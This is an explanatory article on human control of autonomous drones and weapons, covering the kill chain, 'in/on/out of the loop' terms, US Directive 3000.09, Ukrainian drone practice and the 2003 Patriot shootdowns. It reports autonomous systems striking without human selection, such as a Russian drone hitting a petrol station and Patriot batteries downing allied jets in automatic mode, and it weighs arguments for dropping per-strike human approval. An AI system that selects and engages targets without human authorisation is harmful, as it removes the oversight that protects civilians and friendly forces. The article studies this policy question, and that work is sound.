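# Human control of autonomous drones and weapons: approval, supervision, override and advance authorisation

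## The steps of an attack and where a person can intervene

Human control of autonomous weapons is how people decide what a weapon attacks when software does part of the work. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, whether by firing at them, bombing them or flying into them. Militaries can keep a person in charge by having someone approve each strike, watch the weapon and stop it, set its targets and area before launch, or keep a way of calling it back.

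Small drones have made it urgent to choose among these. In Ukraine, drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They depend on a continuous link to an operator, and when jamming, terrain or distance breaks it, most of them crash or drift off course. Armies therefore want drones that can keep operating without the link. This shifts tasks from people to the drones, and some of those tasks matter far more than others.

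### From finding a target to checking the damage

A strike on a supply truck goes through five steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain. First, the attackers find the truck, using a reconnaissance drone, a satellite or a line of acoustic sensors to detect something moving on a road. Next, they identify it as an army truck, a farmer's truck or perhaps a decoy. Then a person or a program selects it as the target. The fourth step is engagement, which includes timing the shot, releasing the weapon and steering it to the target. Last, the attackers assess whether they hit the truck, whether they need to strike again and whether the blast hurt anyone else.

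Identifying a target and selecting it are different steps. A crew may know that an object is an enemy truck and still leave it alone because a bus has stopped beside it or a better target is coming up the road. Official language tends to treat the two as one step. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

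Even when every step of an attack is done by hand, people divide the work, and the person flying the drone is often not the one who decides to attack. CSIS counts three to six people behind one strike by a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by live video from its nose. The pilot works with an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

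Software can take over any of these steps separately. The Department of Defense says that, while a human still picks the target, software may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot, and handle terminal guidance, which is onboard steering over the last stretch. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine.

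Navigation is separate from all five steps. A drone may plot its own route to an area without satellite positioning, then circle until a person approves the strike. Alternatively, a pilot may fly it by hand to the edge of a field and then switch on software that picks the target. The term "autonomous drone" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which function is autonomous. CSIS writes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that does everything on board, but later writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements are consistent only if CSIS is using "autonomy" and "autonomous" in different senses.

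International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and carry out these steps. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires them to take all feasible care to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

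Distinction depends heavily on identifying the truck correctly. Proportionality depends on who is near it when the explosive arrives, which may differ from who was there ten minutes earlier. The duty of precaution lasts as long as anyone can still change the outcome. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States holds that these duties already call for human judgement, at levels the Pentagon terms "appropriate", while many other states in the UN weapons talks want a stricter standard.

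### In, on and out of the loop

Writers most commonly use three terms to describe the human role. With a *human in the loop*, no strike happens until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon engages by itself unless a supervising person stops it. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an engagement after launch or activation.

The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering. In a control loop, a sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with the desired value and sends a correction to a motor, and the sensor reads the result. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The engineer Thomas Sheridan also distinguished driving a remote machine directly from what he called supervisory control.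 There, the machine runs its own loop of sensors and motors, and a person monitors it from outside, reprogrammes it or takes over through a longer loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his drawing of this and suggests that it may be one of the earliest to show such a loop. Researchers on aircraft, vehicles and military systems later added "on the loop" for a person who could step in but did not have to.

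Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, applied all three terms to weapons in its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In the wording that DiNapoli quotes, in-the-loop weapons are robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions", and out-of-the-loop weapons "without any human input or interaction". The last definition is usable only if it refers to the time after launch. Otherwise it would cover almost nothing, since somebody builds, programs and launches every weapon.

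American officials first treated "in the loop" as a kind of promise, then began to weaken it. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against small drones told reporters that the military had no authority for "a human out of the loop". By 2024, according to DiNapoli, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, no longer thought a person could be kept in the loop for every decision a machine makes.

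DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing people as in, on or out of the loop, mainly because the label depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver, who steers and sets the speed, is in the loop if the process is driving but on the loop if it is keeping distance. Similarly, the pilot of a crewed fighter will give orders to the Air Force's planned drone wingmen much as a coach calls plays, and could reasonably be described as in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

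The terms also set no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement, so an operator who clicks "approve" after a glance is as much in the loop as one who has studied the target for an hour. DiNapoli argues that focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from people involved earlier, whose design and planning choices may have determined most of the outcome.

Wilson and colleagues object to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In a robot, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the motors, forming a loop. A decision-making system usually has no loop, because it draws information from many places and the decision does not normally flow back to them. The phrase is also confusing because, in everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. A reader who learns that a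 human is in the loop may therefore think the person has control when they only receive information.

Their paper deals with AI decision systems in general, and only part of its criticism applies to weapons. A drone homing in on a truck runs a real control loop, from camera to software to rotors and back to the camera. But choosing that truck as a target is the kind of decision the paper discusses. "Loop" therefore describes the steering rather well but the choice of target badly, even though people mostly use the word for that choice. People still use the three terms because they are short and mark one real difference, whether the weapon waits for a person.

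### The American definitions

The word "loop" does not appear in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target, and its glossary has three categories:

- An **autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
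- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones to a human on the loop. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input is autonomous even if an operator supervises it. Many autonomous weapons, unlike purely semi-autonomous ones, need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

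The Department of Defense changed "human-supervised" in its original 2012 directive to "operator-supervised" in the 2023 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had also been removed from the main definition. These changes seem to make little difference, since the newer glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The directive may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update to it within 90 days and a review every year after that. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) attributes the pressure for revision to the spread of AI in weapons, which has exposed how little agreement there is on what an autonomous weapon is.

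Under the Department of Defense's 2023 wording, an operator may select a group of targets instead of a single object, but the group must be discrete. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A weapon that an operator sends against a specific convoy can therefore be semi-autonomous, while one set to attack any truck of a certain type is autonomous.

Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They too count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected target when it switches on. The procedures can't guarantee this. If the selected truck has driven off and another has taken its place, the missile may hit a vehicle that nobody chose.

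The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also overlap, because the first uses "can" and the second uses "is intended to". A drone that can pick its own targets, but that its owners intend to use only with approval, fits both. The Department of Defense resolves part of the overlap by putting weapons with both modes through the approval process for autonomous weapons.

It is less clear whether the definition covers software that directs other weapons. CSIS argues that programs that combine sensor feeds, assign targets and choose when to strike will soon select and engage targets as the directive defines those terms, yet officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the missile. It proposes adding such software to the definition. The proposal has some merit, because the directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that only proposes targets may well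 be exempt. An operator can then formally select every target, but from a list that software has already narrowed to a few.

### Three questions that sort every arrangement

The human role can be described without the term "loop" by stating what the person decides, when they decide it, and what happens if they do nothing. Wilson and colleagues ask designers of decision systems a version of the last question, which is whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first.

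Suppose a drone is approaching a military truck on a road behind the front. Four arrangements could govern the next few minutes.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | When | If the person does nothing | Directive category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-strike approval, with a live link | Whether to attack this truck | Shortly before the attack, with the truck on screen | The drone does not attack | Semi-autonomous |
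| Selection followed by terminal guidance | Which truck to attack | Before the last stretch of flight | No attack before selection; after it, the drone strikes | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervision with a veto | Whether to stop an attack the software has chosen | While the drone closes in | The drone strikes | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Advance authorisation, with no link after launch | Which kind of vehicle, in what area and for how long | Before launch, perhaps hours earlier | The drone strikes a vehicle that fits | Autonomous |

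If the operator is distracted, unsure or cut off by jamming, a truck survives when the drone needs approval to attack, but not when the drone attacks unless vetoed. The operator may otherwise see the same screen and have the same time to decide in both cases.

In selection followed by terminal guidance, the drone needs a person's decision to start the attack, as it does under approval, but then continues unless someone stops it. Suppose the operator marks the truck and the link fails ten seconds before impact. If a bus then pulls up alongside, the operator may not see it and cannot call the drone off. The strike still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

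Under advance authorisation, the commander approves a target profile (the pattern of sensor data that the drone treats as a target), a place and a period, rather than an attack on a particular truck. Whether that decision is sound depends on how well the commander foresaw what else there would match the profile. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

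A single flight can combine several of these arrangements. A drone might need its operator's approval for every strike while its link holds, then attack targets that match a profile loaded before take-off once jamming begins. The operator is in the loop before the jamming and out of it afterwards, so the three questions have to be answered separately for each phase of the flight.

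## Human approval of each strike

Per-strike approval means that no drone attacks until a person approves that particular strike. This is hardest to maintain in Ukraine, where Russian jamming keeps cutting the radio links people need to approve strikes. Ukraine's government says that people still make the final decision on every target.

### What the operator sees and confirms

A basic first-person-view drone needs no approval button, because its pilot approves the strike by steering the drone all the way into the target.

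Newer drones separate choosing a target from steering to it. Software searches the video for vehicles and people and draws a box around each one it finds. The operator chooses a target, and a drone with the right software can then lock on and steer itself. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025), which relays a report by the German newspaper *Bild*, describes green boxes in strike footage that Ukraine's Azov corps published from the Dobropillia area, near Pokrovsk.

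The software may find the target before the operator does. A soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI can spot a target and draw a box around it from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all (Martyshchenko, 2026, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*). An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It put the average recognition range in combat at about one kilometre, up from 300 metres, with two kilometres in the best case.

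What operators confirm therefore depends on how clearly they can see the target. An operator who can make out a tank's turret confirms that the object is a tank, while one who sees only a smudge in a green box mostly confirms that the software may continue. In both cases the operator must still judge, without help from the box, whether anyone else is nearby and whether this is the right moment to strike.

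Ukrainian units had a practical reason to keep human approval. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told GZERO Media of cases in which recognition software misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who noticed the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

### A link, time and attention

Approving each strike requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator who can give the decision enough attention. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, sets out these three conditions in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) and argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The evidence that it has done so is strongest for the link and weakest for the operator's attention.

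OSW, a Warsaw think tank, estimates in its commentary *Game of drones* that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024. It also estimates that 60 to 80 percent of strikes by first-person-view drones fail to destroy their targets, though armour accounts for some of these failures. CSIS reports that drones succeed in about 10 to 20 percent of engagements when they depend on constant manual control and a stable link, and in 70 to 80 percent when they can navigate by themselves. At those rates, one or two self-navigating drones can do the work of eight or nine manually controlled ones. Some of CSIS's interviewees make these systems, so the figures may somewhat overstate the gain. Even if the gain is half as large, an army that requires a live link until impact needs more drones for the same number of successful strikes.

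The belt of ground that drones watch and attack has also become deeper. In February 2025 Ukraine launched a project to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, OSW writes. By August 2026 the commander of Ukraine's drone forces put the zone at roughly 25 kilometres on each side of the line, while other assessments put it at 15 to 20 kilometres and widening, according to Carey. Greater depth makes the radio link harder to maintain, because hills and the horizon block signals to a low-flying drone, often just as it descends towards its target. A pilot in the Kharkiv region said he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that the hit would probably have been impossible without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which cites Reuters.

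The time available depends much more on the target. An operator may have several minutes to approve a strike on a parked truck. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drone flies at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour and covers a kilometre in six or seven seconds. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, thinks AI systems could eventually become too fast for people to keep up with. In a fuller version of his remarks on the Ukrainian site dev.ua, he said people would then only slow the process down. This is a forecast, and according to the same Reuters report, drones are still mostly flown by pilots.

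Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera footage for enemy equipment, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. That is more than one a minute around the clock, and people still have to validate the targets. The total covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how many targets each analyst has to check. Carey writes that operators report engagements happening faster than they can meaningfully review them, but he gives no counts.

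A shortage of soldiers makes the problem worse. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until this summer, says drones now carry out over 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and that one brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Some units respond by giving each person more aircraft. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a group that assigns a whole raid to a single operator.

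Operators have too little attention for each target mainly when software supplies a queue of targets or one person handles several aircraft. A pilot who flies one drone to one target has a much easier task, and software that takes over the steering lets that pilot pay more attention to the target.

### When the drone finishes the attack alone

Terminal guidance is the difficult case for per-strike approval. The operator flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. The software then finds the same object in each frame of video and steers the drone towards it. The operator can usually still override the drone while the link holds. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the target, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* presents as the technology's main advantage.

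A person has clearly decided something here, since somebody chose this truck at a known place and moment. Nobody has decided to strike the scene as it stands when the drone arrives. How much that matters depends first on the time between the two. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour leaves these gaps, in which a car is assumed to travel at 50 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian at five:

| Distance left at lock-on | Time to impact | How far a car can travel | How far a pedestrian can walk |
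|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 11 seconds | 150 metres | 15 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 36 seconds | 500 metres | 50 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 1 kilometre | 100 metres |

An operator who locks on at 300 metres can probably see almost everyone who could reach the truck before the explosion. At two kilometres, the operator would have to check a kilometre of road in each direction through a small camera, at the distance where it shows least detail. The decision is then partly a prediction of who will be near the truck when the drone explodes, which is much less true at 300 metres. A longer recognition range helps a drone survive jamming, but it means the operator decides earlier and with a worse picture.

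Location matters as much as distance. Carey notes that a drone may pass over civilians' homes, its own side's soldiers and deserted enemy ground in a single flight. Even a lock from two kilometres carries little risk if the truck is in a field with nobody for a kilometre around, but 11 seconds may be too long if it is outside a busy shop.

The target can also move into different surroundings after the operator marks it. If a drone locks onto a truck from one kilometre away, the truck may drive half a kilometre before the drone catches it. The drone will still follow it if it leaves the open road where it was marked and enters a village. The truck's crew may also stop and surrender. A drone that only tracks the truck cannot respond to either event as a pilot with a live picture could.

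All this assumes that the drone stays locked on to the approved target. CSIS found that AI systems had difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets, and OSW reported that poor video from onboard cameras prevented accurate identification and tracking. If the software loses the truck behind some trees and locks on to a car instead, the drone hits a target that nobody chose, even though the operator followed the approval procedure.

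### Fire-and-forget missiles and the one-click interceptor

Long before they had small drones, armies used fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to the target after launch. The gunner of an American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks it onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover, and cannot call the missile back. American policy classifies both these missiles and locked-on drones as semi-autonomous.

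If the gunner decided on that strike, then an operator who locked a drone onto a truck from 300 metres away also decided on the drone's strike. The drone operator may have had a better view, because he flew the drone up to the target first. The comparison weakens with distance, because a missile crosses a kilometre in seconds, while a small drone takes more than half a minute. It also weakens if the operator never made out the target and relied on the box the software drew around it.

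In June 2026 Ukraine announced an air-defence drone that leaves the operator even less to do. In a combat trial in the Kharkiv region, it had shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, software handled 95 percent of the engagement, from launch to the destruction of the target. Chomsky's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* says the operator follows targets in real time, selects one and gives the command to engage. The interceptor then flies out, recognises the target as it approaches and guides itself in. Fedorov said the manufacturer had gone from prototype to combat use in less than a year.

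The system still has per-strike approval, because no interceptor launches without the click, and the click determines which target the interceptor pursues. The 95 percent is the share of the work that software does, which is a poor measure of how much the click matters.

The operator gives approval much earlier than with a locked-on attack drone, though, before the interceptor is anywhere near the Shahed. The software makes the final identification, and if a second aircraft has come close in the meantime, it has to tell the two apart. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a planned battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step, which would put the human decision at the end of the flight.

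Early approval is easier to defend for a target in the air than for one on the ground. A Shahed has no crew, and bystanders do not wander into the path of an interceptor at altitude. Debris can still kill people below, and the interceptor might hit a friendly aircraft, but the operator has far fewer possibilities to foresee than one who targets a truck on a road. Approval also takes little time. Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*, or about 115 a day across the country. That average does not reflect mass raids, in which many drones arrive at once. For those, Ukraine also has Octopus, an interceptor that needs no approval for each engagement.

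### The case that approval is "effectively dead"

Carey writes that the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead". Approval needs a communications link, time and attention, and he argues that modern electronic warfare removes all three. He concludes that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions cannot be the main one. In his view it is worse than having none, because an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds exercises no judgement and merely signs off on the machine's. He thinks responsibility should rest on decisions that people really make, so he would attach it to choices made before the fighting, including maps that set how much autonomy a drone may use in each area.

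Jamming does not stop the approval requirement from protecting people. When a drone that needs approval loses its link, it doesn't attack, so the army wastes a drone but anyone near the target is unharmed. Carey's argument about jamming therefore also needs the premise that armies at war will refuse to accept such losses. Ukraine's plans support this premise, since its defence ministry wants every drone on the front line to have computer vision and AI, largely so that attacks can continue without the link.

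Operator overload is a more serious problem for approval. A tired operator with a long queue may approve a strike they would have refused after a night's sleep, which is the kind of error approval is meant to prevent. Carey's argument would be strongest on this point, but here he relies on operators' reports and gives no figures.

Carey's claim that hasty approval is worse than none is too strong. It could be true if it gave commanders false confidence and led them to neglect better precautions. But a quick look can catch a gross error, such as a targeting box around a friendly soldier. Whether hasty approval is worse than none depends on how many errors people catch and how much less careful commanders become elsewhere, and Carey doesn't measure either.

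He also narrows the claim. He concedes that fibre-optic drones have a link that nobody can jam, and that calmer settings still allow deliberate approval. The remaining claim, that approval of each engagement cannot be the primary safeguard where jamming is heavy and the pace is high, is reasonable but much weaker than calling such approval "dead".

Carey also finds a contradiction between two statements by a British armed forces minister, that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to remove the human "when required". The statements are consistent if human approval is a default with exceptions, but that gives the public much less assurance than "must" suggests, particularly if the exceptions cover the most intense fighting.

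### Fibre-optic links and slower operations

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. OSW reports that the cable carries clear video with almost no delay and that jamming and hills don't affect it. The operator can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away at the last moment if a bus appears, so there is no gap in human control like the one terminal guidance creates. This almost completely resolves Carey's concern about the link.

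Fibre-optic drones cost more than ordinary ones, need larger batteries, manoeuvre less well and carry less explosive. About 90 percent of the fibre on the market comes from China. Each drone still needs a pilot, so the cable does not reduce the human attention required.

Ukraine had its first fibre-optic drones in 2023 but set them aside to develop AI guidance. Russia introduced its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025. OSW counts them among the key advantages that helped Russia push Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. Ukraine then returned to fibre-optic drones, with deliveries to its military from April 2025. An army can therefore keep a pilot in control all the way to the target despite heavy jamming, as Russia did when it gained ground with these drones.

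Human approval also remains in use wherever a strike can be delayed. A planner considering a strike on a bridge or a fuel depot may have days to study the images, ask a lawyer and choose an hour when few people are about. The Cipher Brief recommends reserving true human-in-the-loop control for such low-tempo, high-stakes decisions and supervising faster defensive systems in other ways, but this division leaves out many attacks at the front. A truck crossing a road watched by drones will be gone in a few minutes, and striking it may still kill civilians.

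### Ukraine's policy and practice

In late 2026 Ukraine's stated policy is that a human operator chooses each target and decides to engage it. *Smart weapons*, which the defence ministry published some time after March 2026, sets out this policy and adds that a drone locked onto its target may continue after it loses contact. According to the ministry's *Defense AI Center A1*, Tsvok said in the spring that Ukraine was not pursuing fully autonomous combat systems, because people must keep control of final decisions. The policy thus allows terminal guidance and does not require a person to remain able to stop the strike until impact.

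Small Wars Journal describes a stricter rule, writing that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. This cannot be right as stated, because the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promotes software that steers drones through this stage, for instance in *AI-driven army*. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) gives a more plausible version, in which the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Even this is hard to reconcile with an interceptor whose operator clicks once and whose software recognises the target on approach, unless the click counts as verification.

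The policy has little legal basis. UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS had earlier found no formal Ukrainian definition of the term. No published framework therefore defines what counts as a human decision under the ministry's rule and public statements. A minister could presumably loosen them without parliament's approval.

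Senior Ukrainian officials have pushed for greater autonomy. Fedorov's ultimate objective as minister was full drone autonomy, according to The Cipher Brief. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, head of the President's Office, called for a move to autonomous systems that identify targets and manoeuvre independently, and said that Ukraine was already developing some (Hollingworth, 2026, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*). Yet in its submission to a UN process on military AI, Ukraine listed the emergence of fully autonomous weapons and the loss of human control among the main risks. Yevhenii Khmara, whom parliament appointed defence minister in August, has promised to continue his predecessor's technological course (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s new defense minister says he already knows Russia’s strategy*).

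Russia's use of autonomous drones adds to the pressure on human approval. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its target itself, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

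Ukrainian practice may have gone beyond the stated policy at least once. According to the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose account UNITED24 Media relays from *New Scientist*, ten quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no communications link and no human oversight after launch. He says operators later sent other drones to check and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only evidence for the strike, and the ministry's current rules would forbid such a strike.

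Everyday practice is harder to classify. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade flies Bumblebee drones, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat. Their software can identify a particular target from a database, lock on and complete the attack. LB.ua reports that the drones work with or without a pilot. A flight without one follows Ukrainian policy if a soldier chose the target before the pilot stopped controlling the drone, but not if the drone chose it. The public descriptions don't make clear which happens.

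## Weapons that fire unless a supervisor stops them

Supervision with a veto reverses the default of per-strike approval, so the weapon fires unless a supervisor stops it. Navies and air-defence units accepted this decades ago because a missile heading for a ship may arrive before anyone has decided how to respond.

### Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot

Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers that links a ship's radar to its missiles. Crews can choose how much to leave to the computer by selecting one of four modes, according to P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009). In semi-automatic mode, the crew works with the computer to judge when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special" mode, the crew sets priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to meet them. In automatic mode, the crew still receives the information but the system works without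 them. In "casualty" mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. A captain can therefore require approval for each shot in a crowded strait and rely on a veto during a missile attack.

The cautious setting does not prevent mistakes. In 1988 officers on the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In December 2024 another cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the cruiser's crew as under stress from a volley of Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles that came earlier than expected.

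Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for, tracks and fires at objects whose speed and course fit its settings, unless the crew stops it. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. A supervisor can hardly judge a target in that time, so the crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic.

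The US Army's Patriot is a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only once an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of other traffic, where its software is far more likely to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, calls the software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

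When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles involved steps too fast and complex to carry out by hand. The Army left the war with great confidence in automatic mode. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of what research on automation implied for air defence, but he could not persuade Patriot's developers and trainers to be more careful.

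### How much time a supervisor has

Suppose a base can shoot at drones within five kilometres. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would reach the base 100 seconds after entering that range. If ten arrive together and one supervisor considers them in turn, the supervisor has 10 seconds for each. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in 30 seconds, so the supervisor would have three seconds for each of ten missiles.

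The supervisor never gets all of this time, because the radar has to detect the object and follow it long enough to classify it, and the weapon has to aim, fire and reach it. The last two columns of the table assume, for illustration, that these steps take 20 seconds in total. The middle row is for a jet-powered drone such as Russia's Geran-4.

| Threat | Total time | Each, if ten arrive | Total after 20 seconds of delays | Each, if ten arrive |
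|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 50 m/s, from 5 km | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Jet-powered drone at 150 m/s, from 5 km | 33 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 13 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Missile at 300 m/s, from 9 km | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |

The delays take up a fifth of the time available against the slow drone, leaving eight seconds, and two-thirds of it against the missile, leaving one second. A supervisor may be able to notice in eight seconds that one track is following a friendly flight path, but one second is too short for any meaningful judgement.

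Running out of time has different consequences under per-strike approval and under a veto. Suppose a supervisor can review only six of ten suspected drones before they arrive. Under per-strike approval, the other four reach the base. Under a veto, the weapon fires at those four without review, and if one is a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. Supervisors can save time by judging a raid as a whole, since ten objects flying in from enemy territory are probably all hostile, but this fails when a friendly aircraft is returning by the same route.

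Large raids can exceed any such budget. Ukraine first lost a Patriot when 75 Gerans, Russia's version of the Shahed, attacked it one after another, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*. The defenders shot down 73, but the raid damaged the Patriot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three airmen.

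The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March and had just begun its descent. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe challenge, a radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

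The battery that shot down the Tornado was probably in automatic mode. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on that mode, and class slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) state that the shootdowns were "believed to be" in it. However, the British ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which sounds like a deliberate act.

Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, but this includes the missile's flight, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures. The British figure has better support than Hawley's because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both countries' personnel.

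On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, whose F/A-18 was returning to its aircraft carrier from near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the command centre ordered two launches.

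Hawley interprets that order differently. After the Tornado's loss, units had left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found the F/A-18.

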